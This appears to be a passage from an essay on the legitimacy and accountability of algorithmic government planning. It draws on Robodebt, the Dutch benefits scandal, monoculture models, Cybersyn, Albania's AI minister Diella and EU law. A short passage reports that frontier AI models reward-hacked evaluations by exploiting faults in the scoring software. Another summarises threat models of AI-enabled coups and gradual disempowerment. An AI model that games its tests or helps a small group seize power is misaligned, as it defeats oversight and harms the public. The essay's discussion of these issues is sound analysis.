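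Voters removed the government in 2022, and its successor set up the Royal Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal court.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

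Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance and must pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe, explains that the tax authority read a 2005 law as "all or nothing". If parents had received €9,000 but could not prove they had paid the last €100 of their own contribution, they owed the full €9,000. Some families had to repay about €30,000 for each of several years.

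An algorithm helped to decide whom to investigate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it learned from experience which applications were likely to contain errors, and it gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Officials could not see the reasons for a score. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, so it had an incentive to seize money whether or not the accusations were true. Amnesty describes the algorithm as a small but important part of the scandal, but clerks applying the all-or-nothing rule by hand would still have ruined families.

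Between 2012 and 2019 the authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, without an adequate basis in 94 per cent of cases. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 68,376 people had come forward by January 2024, of whom the government had recognised 33,335 as victims. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), though that figure does not show how many removals the debts caused.

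Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, fourteen years after Parliament had passed the law. In 2017 the Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and the tax authority's chief legal adviser wrote a memo about serious problems. Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020. Parents' lawyers, journalists, the Ombudsman and individual members of parliament kept up the pressure. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and formed another government.

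The Dutch House of Representatives' own inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blames the cabinet, parliament and the courts. It also finds that politicians and journalists drove demand for harsh treatment of fraud. This complicates Sen's argument, because the press and parliament helped cause the mistake before they helped correct it.

The correction has also produced mistakes. After criticism that payments were too slow, the government offered €30,000 to anyone who passed a light initial check. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports claims by people closely involved that at least 20,000 recipients were not real victims. If they are right, the ministry misspent at least €600 million. NL Times puts the expected cost of the whole compensation operation at €11.7 billion.

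The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) concluded that Dutch legal safeguards did eventually work, but warned that the failings were serious and systemic. Both points seem right, and seem to apply to Australia as well. Neither scheme was an optimiser, and elected governments created both. But the agencies that ran the schemes did not correct them, despite warnings from their own lawyers, and it was people outside the agencies who did so, with the help of courts that the agencies did not control.

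### Ten regions and one model

Each scheme also applied one rule to a whole country. No Australian state calculated these benefits differently, so nobody could point to one that had avoided the mistake.

Suppose ten regions each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious error in their food plans. If the regions decide separately and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, that chance is one in ten. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. The shared model does have an advantage, because the chance that at least one region fails is only 10 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent when the regions decide separately.

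When regions decide separately, a region in trouble almost always has neighbours that can sell it food and whose plans it can copy. If they share a model and it fails, no region is left unaffected for the others to learn from. Suppose there are ten regions, each with a 10 per cent risk of an error under either system, and that a region loses 10 units a year until it corrects the error. Correction takes one year if the region can learn from a neighbour and five if it can't. The average total loss is then 10 units with separate decisions and 50 with the shared model. The shared model would have to cut the risk of error from 10 per cent to 2 per cent to do as well.

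A good model might manage that, particularly if it replaced ten badly informed officials. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Ten famines in the same year could destroy a society that would have survived ten famines spread over a century. But regions are rarely as independent as in the example, because their officials read the same research and may buy the same software.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

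Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms rank the same applicants, each using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that is more accurate than any recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then take turns in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

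Suppose three people apply and only one is good. A recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and third 25 per cent. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 58 per cent of the time, second 21 per cent and third 21 per cent.

If both firms use recruiters, the first firm hires the good applicant half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter makes a new choice between the good applicant and the remaining weak one, and picks the good one 62.5 per cent of the time. The good applicant therefore gets a job 81.25 per cent of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and the good applicant gets a job only 79 per cent of the time.

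Each firm still does better by choosing the algorithm. If its rival uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the good applicant from about 41 to 46 per cent. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises the chance from about 38 to 39.5 per cent. So both firms switch, and each ends up with a chance of about 39.5 per cent, down from about 41 per cent when both used recruiters.

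Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions on how the rankings go wrong, there is always some more accurate algorithm that has this effect. Not every more accurate algorithm does. If the one in the example ranked the good applicant first 70 per cent of the time, sharing it would beat using recruiters. The loss in the example is also small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave, but it leaves open how large the loss could be in other models. A planner who tests a model in one region therefore cannot predict from that test how well the model will do when every region uses it.

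### Many centres of decision

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying polycentric governance, in which many partly independent decision-making centres have overlapping authority. This arrangement lies between one central authority and complete independence. Fernández Salguero lists its usual features as local monitoring, rules at several levels and ways of settling conflicts, and points out that it is not the same as privatisation.

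In the valley, the farmers on each canal might agree on a rota for water, a river board might divide the water between canals, and a court might hear disputes. If one canal's rota wastes water, its farmers can see a better one on the next canal. If the farmers on one canal take more than their share, the board can step in. In Nepal, Ostrom and her colleagues found that farmer-run irrigation systems generally delivered more water to the fields at the far end of the canals, and produced more food, than government-run ones. The farmers' canals were often simpler than those built by government engineers, but the farmers could watch one another and change rules that did not work.

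Ostrom thought local control sometimes failed. A few powerful families can take over a village water group, and neighbours may lack the scientific knowledge to see that their groundwater is running out. Overlapping authorities can also each leave a problem to the others. Amnesty thinks oversight of the Dutch tax authority failed partly because it was divided among several bodies. For the atmosphere, ten countries that set their own emissions are already ten separate decision-makers, and they still free ride. They can learn from one another's carbon taxes and solar subsidies, but they need a common rule to limit total emissions.

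### Chile's Cybersyn

A central system can also include ways to find its own mistakes. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile invited Stafford Beer, a British expert on management and control systems, to help run the industries it was nationalising. Under the project, called Cybersyn, factories would send production figures to the capital by telex, a network of connected typewriters, and software would look for unusual changes.

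If a factory's output fell unexpectedly, its managers would receive the warning first. It would go to a higher level only if they did not solve the problem within a set time. At the top level, officials would meet in an operations room with screens to discuss what to do. Fernández Salguero considers this combination of local data, selective warnings and human decisions the most interesting part of the project, since it was never a system for computing one best plan.

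Cybersyn, the system Stafford Beer designed for Chile's government, was good at noticing and tracing problems. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used its telex network to find out where goods were short and direct the lorries that were still running. But the data covered factories much better than it covered the people who needed the goods. Beer also designed a meter for the public to signal how satisfied they were, but the government never used it.

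Cybersyn never solved the problems it was meant to address, as Martinez concludes from the shortages and black markets of those years. This is weak evidence against the design, because the government had imposed price controls on thousands of goods, which would have caused shortages with or without a telex network, and the system was still incomplete when the army overthrew Allende in September 1973. Cybersyn is therefore an example of how to build feedback into planning, but it provides almost no evidence about how well this works.

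### Testing before use

Defenders of optimisation can answer much of this by pointing out that people can test a model before using it. If one in ten Robodebt demands was wrong, a random sample of 50 files would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one wrong demand. To find it, officials needed only to compare the averaged incomes with payslips. The Royal Commission found that they instead launched the full online system without properly evaluating the pilot, and never tested the screens on the people who would use them.

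A published model is also easier to inspect than a minister's reasoning. Outsiders can run it on thousands of invented cases, changing one fact at a time to see how that affects the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, consider having a body audit them, and give frontline staff better ways to report problems.

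Once someone finds a fault in a shared model, a single change can remove it everywhere. In the ten-region example, the shared model was worse because correction took five years. If auditors could find the fault within one year, the average loss would be 10 under both arrangements. A planner could also try a new model in two regions first and keep the old one elsewhere for comparison. The regions that waited would miss the benefits of a good model for a while, much as the valley did when it added cotton gradually.

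These arguments for testing are strong, but they hold only if the people in charge want to know the results. A legal opinion identified Robodebt's basic fault before the scheme began, and the liver score kept its five-year limit through several revisions. An audit therefore helps most when the auditors can publish their findings without permission and somebody else can act on them. Tests also miss conditions that nobody thought to include.

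Markets and democracies have also been slow to correct mistakes, both on climate change and in finance. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks in many countries had bought similar American mortgage investments and relied on the same few rating agencies, whose models badly underestimated the chance that many borrowers would default together. Competing firms therefore made the same mistake at the same time, without any central planner. Governments then rescued many of the largest banks because they feared the effects of letting them fail. As a result, bankruptcy did not remove the people responsible, and few senior bankers were prosecuted.

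Testing and auditing are harder when an AI system can act for itself. An agent carrying out the plan might depart from its instructions, perhaps in ways its tests had not revealed. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that some of the most advanced models had cheated on its tests by exploiting faults in the scoring software instead of doing the task. When asked, the models could identify this as behaviour their users did not want. Anyone who put such agents in charge of sluices or payments would need records the agents could not alter and a way to stop them without their cooperation.

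## Accountability and the right to decide

Suppose the farming valley's water board has a model that makes no mistakes. The board imposes the plan of 60 grain and 20 cotton, although 75 of the hundred residents would rather grow 70 grain and 10 cotton. The board can show a resident the plan's score if she asks whether the plan is good, but she might also ask what right the board has to impose it on people who disagree. Philosophers call this right legitimacy, and a high score does not obviously give it to the board.

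### Results and procedures

The legal philosopher Danaher explains in *The Threat of Algocracy* that some theories base legitimacy, or the right to rule, entirely on good results, such as less crime or better health. On this view the board should win, because its plan scores 180 and the residents' plan 170. Other theories base legitimacy on procedure, because we often can't know in advance which outcome is best. They require that the people living under a decision be able to understand it and help make it, which favours the residents.

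Danaher finds each view implausible on its own. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure mattered, a respectful and inclusive process could be legitimate even when it clearly led to disaster. He gives weight to both results and procedure, so a large enough improvement in results might justify some loss of participation. A ten-point gain in the valley would hardly justify it, but the gain from 95 to 500 in the ten-country climate model might. But that total also came from a formula, and people who disagree about the formula will disagree about the size of the gain.

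The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a more careful outcome-based theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in which an authority has a claim to your obedience if you act better on your own reasons by following its instructions than by using your own judgement. The ten countries all do better under a common plan than when each decides for itself, so a global optimiser might have this kind of authority. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. What a country eats and how it uses its land may be such matters, though people would disagree about that too.

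### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about which policies are good, but he denies that this gives them authority. His reply to an expert who claims such authority is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who understands nutrition may be correct about your diet and still have no right to plan your meals.

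Danaher sets out the argument that Estlund rejects in four steps:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore authority should lie with an expert elite.

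Estlund objects to the third step because he thinks power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people will not agree on who the experts are, and they may suspect that any group selected for its education shares unnoticed biases. Democracy avoids this dispute because it does not rank some citizens above others.

Estlund still thinks competence matters. Tossing a coin also treats everyone equally, but nobody wants a government to make decisions that way. He thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance and can be justified in a way that people can generally accept.

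An advocate of optimisation might reply that a model, unlike a professor, can be tested publicly, so nobody has to trust its reputation. This weakens the worry about hidden bias, provided people agree on what to test. But if residents reasonably reject the weight of 3 for cotton, a model's skill at maximising a score that includes that weight gives them no reason to obey it. If they had lost a vote instead, they would at least have had an equal share in the decision.

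### The threat of algocracy

Danaher extends Estlund's worry about experts to software. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. This can happen without machines seizing power. A tax authority could use an algorithm to select people for audit only when an official asks, to issue continuous recommendations that officials may override, or to send out court summonses automatically.

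He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. If both premises are true, that reliance threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions improve.

One objection to the first premise is that people need only a rough understanding of the system. Taxpayers, for example, could know just that it looks for likely evaders. Danaher thinks this fails to respect people as equals when the state is coercing them. They don't need to follow every line of code, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead to a decision.

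He gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, to protect business interests or to stop people gaming them. People often cannot explain why a system that learns from data produced a particular result. Programmers also build new programs on top of older ones, until nobody understands the whole system. Amazon's warehouses show how a system can become hard to follow for good reasons. Software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit next to a frying pan. The method saves space and everyone understands its purpose, but workers cannot find anything without a computed route.

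The second premise fits learned predictions better than it fits optimisation models. In the valley, anyone can read the objective and the constraints, and a farmer whose flax was refused can check the reason with two shadow prices. Nobody could read a plan with 12 billion quantities, but in a linear programme each refusal still has a short explanation, which is that the resources were worth more elsewhere. If an AI system estimated the weights or the crop yields, however, the reasons for a refusal would again be opaque. Even a farmer who understands the price of water may have had no say in the weights used to calculate it.

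### Danaher's doubts about the remedies

Danaher thinks dismantling these systems would sacrifice too much. Algorithms help electricity grids use renewable power and help understaffed tax offices find evaders. They might also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, though Danaher notes that programmers can build the same prejudices in, as the Dutch tax authority's risk scores later illustrated. Danaher therefore looks for ways to keep the algorithms while restoring human understanding.

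| Remedy | How it would help | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Officials or courts check decisions and can override them | Reviewers cannot check what nobody can interpret, and citizens would have to trust a new elite of reviewers |
| Enhancing people's minds | Drugs or implants help everyone follow complex decisions | Modest improvements would not be enough, and the technology barely exists |
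| Recording the authorities | Citizens gather their own evidence with cameras and sensors | A recording does not explain how an algorithm reasons |
| Personal AI assistants | Each citizen has software that interprets the government's software | People must trust whoever made it, and may simply defer to it |

Danaher uses chess to explain the last doubt. When he wrote, teams of people and computers played the best chess in the world, but strong players could weaken a team by overruling the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so good that a human partner adds little, which supports his point.

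He concludes that review combined with enhancement is the most promising remedy, but he is not optimistic about it. He may be too pessimistic about review. Judges already decide cases about surgery and bridge-building that they could not have worked out alone, by hearing experts who disagree. Citizens then still have to trust experts, but not a single group of them. This works only if outside experts have access to the system.

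### Explanations for the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people in power owe the community an explanation of how they decide, including the computer systems they use. In his view, they must use power in the right way and have the authority to use it at all, and competent members of the community need to be able to tell whether they meet both conditions. This duty is wider than the one most discussions of explanation consider, in which one person asks about one decision.

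Tribunals cancelled some people's Robodebt debts but did not publish the decisions, so the public learned nothing from them. On Lazar's account, the government still owed everyone else an explanation.

A benefits agency that publishes exactly what its fraud checks look for will help some fraudsters. It could instead let auditors inspect the checks and report publicly, but this would be a weaker form of the openness Lazar asks for, because most citizens would have to trust the auditors.

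### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), by contrast, defends policymaking by AI in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. He reasons that the first purpose of politics is to find a society's basic values, and that the society should then adopt the policies that serve those values best. If AI becomes better than people at finding such policies in some areas, as he thinks it may, he argues that it should have the power to make policy there. He calls the defence shallow because it leaves out problems such as bias and lost freedom, and says that it does not hold until AI has the necessary abilities.

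To test the idea, Sætra imagines a society that discovers a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how. He then considers five objections to using it.

Some people say that humans need political activity to live well. Sætra replies that few people take much part in politics now, and that debates about basic values might attract more of them than debates about tax schedules do. His reply seems fair. Others say that machines should not make decisions that affect human welfare because they have no morality. Sætra points out that this principle would also rule out automated loan decisions and even brake assistance in cars. His point refutes the case for a complete ban, but not the case for requiring a person to take responsibility.

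Sætra's reply to the objection that people must participate only partly succeeds. He would leave the choice of values to the public, and he cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design a rule for delivering donated food. The rule made deliveries more efficient, and participants thought it fairer. But the details that the valley's vote left to its planners showed that values and techniques are hard to separate, and Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political.

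On transparency, he suggests judging the black box by its results, much as politicians judge economists whose methods they do not follow. This works when the goal is right and progress towards it is visible. The UK liver score did well on several of the measures its designers had chosen, but its calculation left out most of the benefit to young patients. People who judge a system by its results can see when it misses its target, but may not notice what the target leaves out. A person also learns very little from good average results about whether the system treated her correctly.

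Accountability is the hardest objection for Sætra. He admits that politicians could not answer for the system as they now answer for their officials, because they would not control it in the same way. He proposes holding the producers legally responsible, or creating a council of people to set the system's direction and supervise it. He also requires backup systems and a way for people to intervene. Legal responsibility would let a court make producers pay for a faulty product, but it would not let voters dismiss them for a bad policy. Voters could elect the council, but its members would be supervising a system they can't understand.

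Sætra shows that none of the five objections rules out delegation in every case. With his safeguards, though, the proposal looks more like an elected body with a very powerful adviser than rule by AI. He has since become more cautious. According to a summary by the University of Oslo, he now argues that if human involvement in politics matters to us, democracy may need new and stronger defences, and that we should resist careless talk of "democratising" AI.

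### A refused field

Suppose the valley's board refuses water to a farmer whose field has no other use. According to the model, a unit of water would add only 0.4 to the value of her harvest, while its shadow price is 0.5. For the refusal to be accountable, she needs a reason she can contest. "The system declined your request" gives her nothing to argue with. If the board tells her the 0.4 assumes sandy soil, she can send in a test showing clay, which would raise the figure to 0.6.

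She also needs an official who has a duty to reply and faces some consequence for replying badly. If the official refuses to listen, an independent body must be able to reverse the decision. Robodebt's victims often lacked all three.

Reversing a decision is awkward under an optimal plan because all the water already has a user. If the farmer wins 6 units on appeal, someone else loses 6. The board could avoid this by holding 6 units back for appeals. The best plan would then be 63 grain and 17 cotton, with a score of 177 instead of 180. The reserve would make appeals worthwhile, but a board judged only by its score would be tempted to drop it to regain the 3 points.

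An appeal can correct the data, but it can't settle a complaint about the objective. If the farmer thinks grain deserves a higher weight because her neighbours are hungry, a soil test won't help her. She needs a say in choosing the objective, through a vote or a legislature.

### Rights in EU law

Danaher wrote when a 1995 directive was in force, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced in 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, people can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain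 its own suitable safeguards. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, and ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see.

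The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone. It must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies in areas such as welfare benefits and jobs, but not to safety systems for water and electricity supply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, organisations may not have to keep the records needed for a good explanation.

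All these rights concern decisions about a particular person. If an optimiser raised the price of water for a whole country, every farmer would be affected, but any one of them would struggle to claim that the system had made a decision about her. The rights would therefore help a farmer contest a refusal of water for her field much more than they would help her contest the weights the optimiser uses.

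EU procurement law gives stronger protection to companies that bid for government contracts, and it comes close to what the farmer needed. An authority must tell losing bidders why they lost and usually wait at least ten days before signing the contract. An independent body can cancel the award in the meantime.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would assess every bid independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". A week later Diella appeared on screens in parliament as an avatar in traditional costume. DW reports that the session collapsed into shouting and walkouts within minutes. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

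In practice, people control Diella. Rama is directly responsible for it. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body, develops and hosts it, as the anti-corruption research centre U4 explains. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's public services website. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* pointed out that the government had not published how the procurement software would work. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reported that Diella would not handle procurement alone.

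Accounts conflict about what Diella has done since then. *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, an article in the Czech magazine Respekt, says that it assesses tenders as well as advising citizens, but government statements suggest otherwise. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated announcement from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister said she aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn.

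The prime minister presented a new system of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026 (the date given in Kokonozi's *Rama*, 2026). 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* credits Diella with more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, and describes procurement as a new task. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* says that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, and that work on the system is only beginning. So fourteen months after Diella's appointment, there was little evidence that it had been choosing contract winners.

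Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to focus on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to early descriptions of the idea, the process will not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and that losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand. If the government keeps this promise, bidders will have reasons they can contest, but they will still need someone who can overturn the result.

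24 ore's *OCCRP*, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over manipulated tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that Diella was a cover for embezzlement. These are allegations, and an investigation into the agency does not show that anyone used Diella to rig a contract.

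Software that scores bids correctly can't stop an official from favouring a firm through the choice of weights. Suppose firm A scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, while firm B scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60 per cent and quality for 40, A wins by 78 to 76. If each counts for half, B wins by 77.5 to 75. An official who wants B to win, and can guess what the firms will offer, only has to choose equal weights in advance, and the algorithm will select B while treating both bids alike.

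McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* describes plans to give Albania's members of parliament 83 AI assistants by the end of 2026. The assistants would summarise sessions and suggest responses during debates. If the government controlled them, it would be advising some of the people whose job is to question it.

### Recourse and friction

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Andrew Sorota criticised the procurement plan in the New York Times. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* summarises their argument that when democratic institutions fail, people may welcome rule by algorithm too quickly, without demanding transparency or a way to challenge its decisions, and then have no recourse when they feel wronged. Rama's promise of manual checks partly addresses this criticism.

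Michael Livermore, the law professor who wrote that article, thinks a deeper problem would remain even with better design. Liberal democracies depend on civil servants who argue with their superiors and delay orders they think are wrong, and on judges who block orders they find unlawful. If software carries out every instruction immediately, a government gains power and loses the people who might have resisted. Livermore calls this extreme an "algoarchy". Keeping humans in the loop would not prevent it if they were isolated workers clicking "approve".

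He considers Albanian procurement one of the more defensible uses, because corruption there is a recognised problem and comparing bids looks like a technical task. But contracts can also help a new community gain a place in politics, or help local leaders build alliances against the governing party, and an algorithm might classify both as favouritism.

Friction has drawbacks that Livermore's argument can obscure. An official with the discretion to resist a bad order can also use it to give her cousin a contract. Resistance doesn't always work, either. Government lawyers warned about Robodebt before it began, but it still ran for years. Objections from inside are useful when the people who make them are safe from punishment and somebody outside hears them. But software that executes a plan by itself would remove even the chance of such an objection.

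### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that many people would give AI some political power, though the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain found that about 25 per cent of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 survey, 51 per cent supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. In Spain 66 per cent were in favour, while in the United Kingdom 69 per cent were against.

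The two figures don't show that support doubled in two years, because the later question also offered people fewer politicians, and some of them may have wanted that more than the algorithm. Both surveys took place before most people had used a chatbot.

An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, published in 2020, is closer to allocating resources. They asked 572 people in Germany to judge different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Participants thought politicians deciding alone gave citizens the most say. They rated politicians working with an algorithm about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results. They rated an algorithm deciding alone lowest on every measure.

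This pattern fits Danaher's mixed theory of legitimacy, since participants cared about both results and having a say. But it is only evidence of what people accept, and people can accept a ruler who has no right to rule. They can also change their minds once a system refuses them something.

### No world electorate

Albanian voters can dismiss Rama if they dislike what he does with Diella. A global optimiser would have no comparable electorate. If each person had one vote, India and China would have more than a third of the votes. With one vote per state, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would count as much as India's 1.4 billion. Many governments would also be voting on behalf of people who never chose them. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy, estimated in 2025 that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies.

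Lazar's duty of explanation would be hard to meet as well. It depends on a community whose members can compare what they know and demand changes, but the world has few newspapers that people everywhere read and no court that everyone can use.

States could also refuse to take part. If they were allowed to stay out, some would free ride, and the problem of enforcement between states would return. If they were forced to join, the optimiser would govern people who had consented neither directly nor through their governments. A treaty signed by every government would only partly solve the problem of consent, since autocracies could sign without their people's agreement.

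The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving it or by complaining, and that complaints often carry more weight when people could leave. A farmer who dislikes the local water board can move to another valley, but nobody could move away from a global optimiser, so people who disliked its decisions could only complain.

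### Power that is hard to take back

Whoever sets the objective of a global optimiser could transfer enormous wealth without breaking any rules. In the valley, a small increase that takes cotton's weight above 6 gives cotton all the water, and an outsider might mistake it for a routine revision. In a plan with millions of weights, very few people could identify the ones that mattered.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because a small group could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how citizens could lose influence more slowly, without a coup. Governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed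 their work and taxes, and that need could weaken if AI did most of the work. Both papers describe possible futures, and neither argument depends on a central optimiser. But an optimiser that already ran the world's supplies would make it much easier for its controllers to keep the power they had gained.

Voting rules can make this less likely. Suppose ten countries set up an optimiser and require seven votes to abolish it. Any four countries that gain from its weights can keep it for ever. If its authority instead ends every five years unless seven countries vote to renew it, any four that are dissatisfied can end it. But they could also threaten to end a good arrangement to get better terms. An expiry date would help only if someone outside the system could actually switch it off, and if countries still had another way to distribute food and fuel the next day.

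### How accountable is the present order?

Advocates of a global optimiser can reply that nobody elected the present system either. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 76 per cent of the world's private wealth and the poorest half 2 per cent, so most people have little influence on what world markets produce. When rich governments bought up much of the early COVID-19 vaccine supply, people in poorer countries could not vote them out.

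Formal power is just as uneven. Five countries can each veto decisions of the UN Security Council. In July 2023 a Russian veto ended the UN's authority to use its main aid route into north-west Syria, where about 4 million people depended on aid. The route stayed shut until the Syrian government agreed to reopen it. Each of the five can also block any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that would remove their vetoes. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important changes need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone.

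This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present allocation is neutral or that people have agreed to it. An optimiser with published weights and an appeals body might well be more accountable than a veto that can be used without giving reasons. But the present order does have the advantage that no single body controls all of it. A country that can't get an IMF loan can try China, and a government that loses a vote in one organisation can look for allies in another.

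The reply also does not explain how the world would get from the present order to a better one. The countries with vetoes and most of the money would have to agree to the optimiser, and they would probably ask for special treatment in its objective or a veto over changes to it. If they got either, the optimiser would enforce much the same inequalities of power as today's, and other countries would have fewer ways around them.
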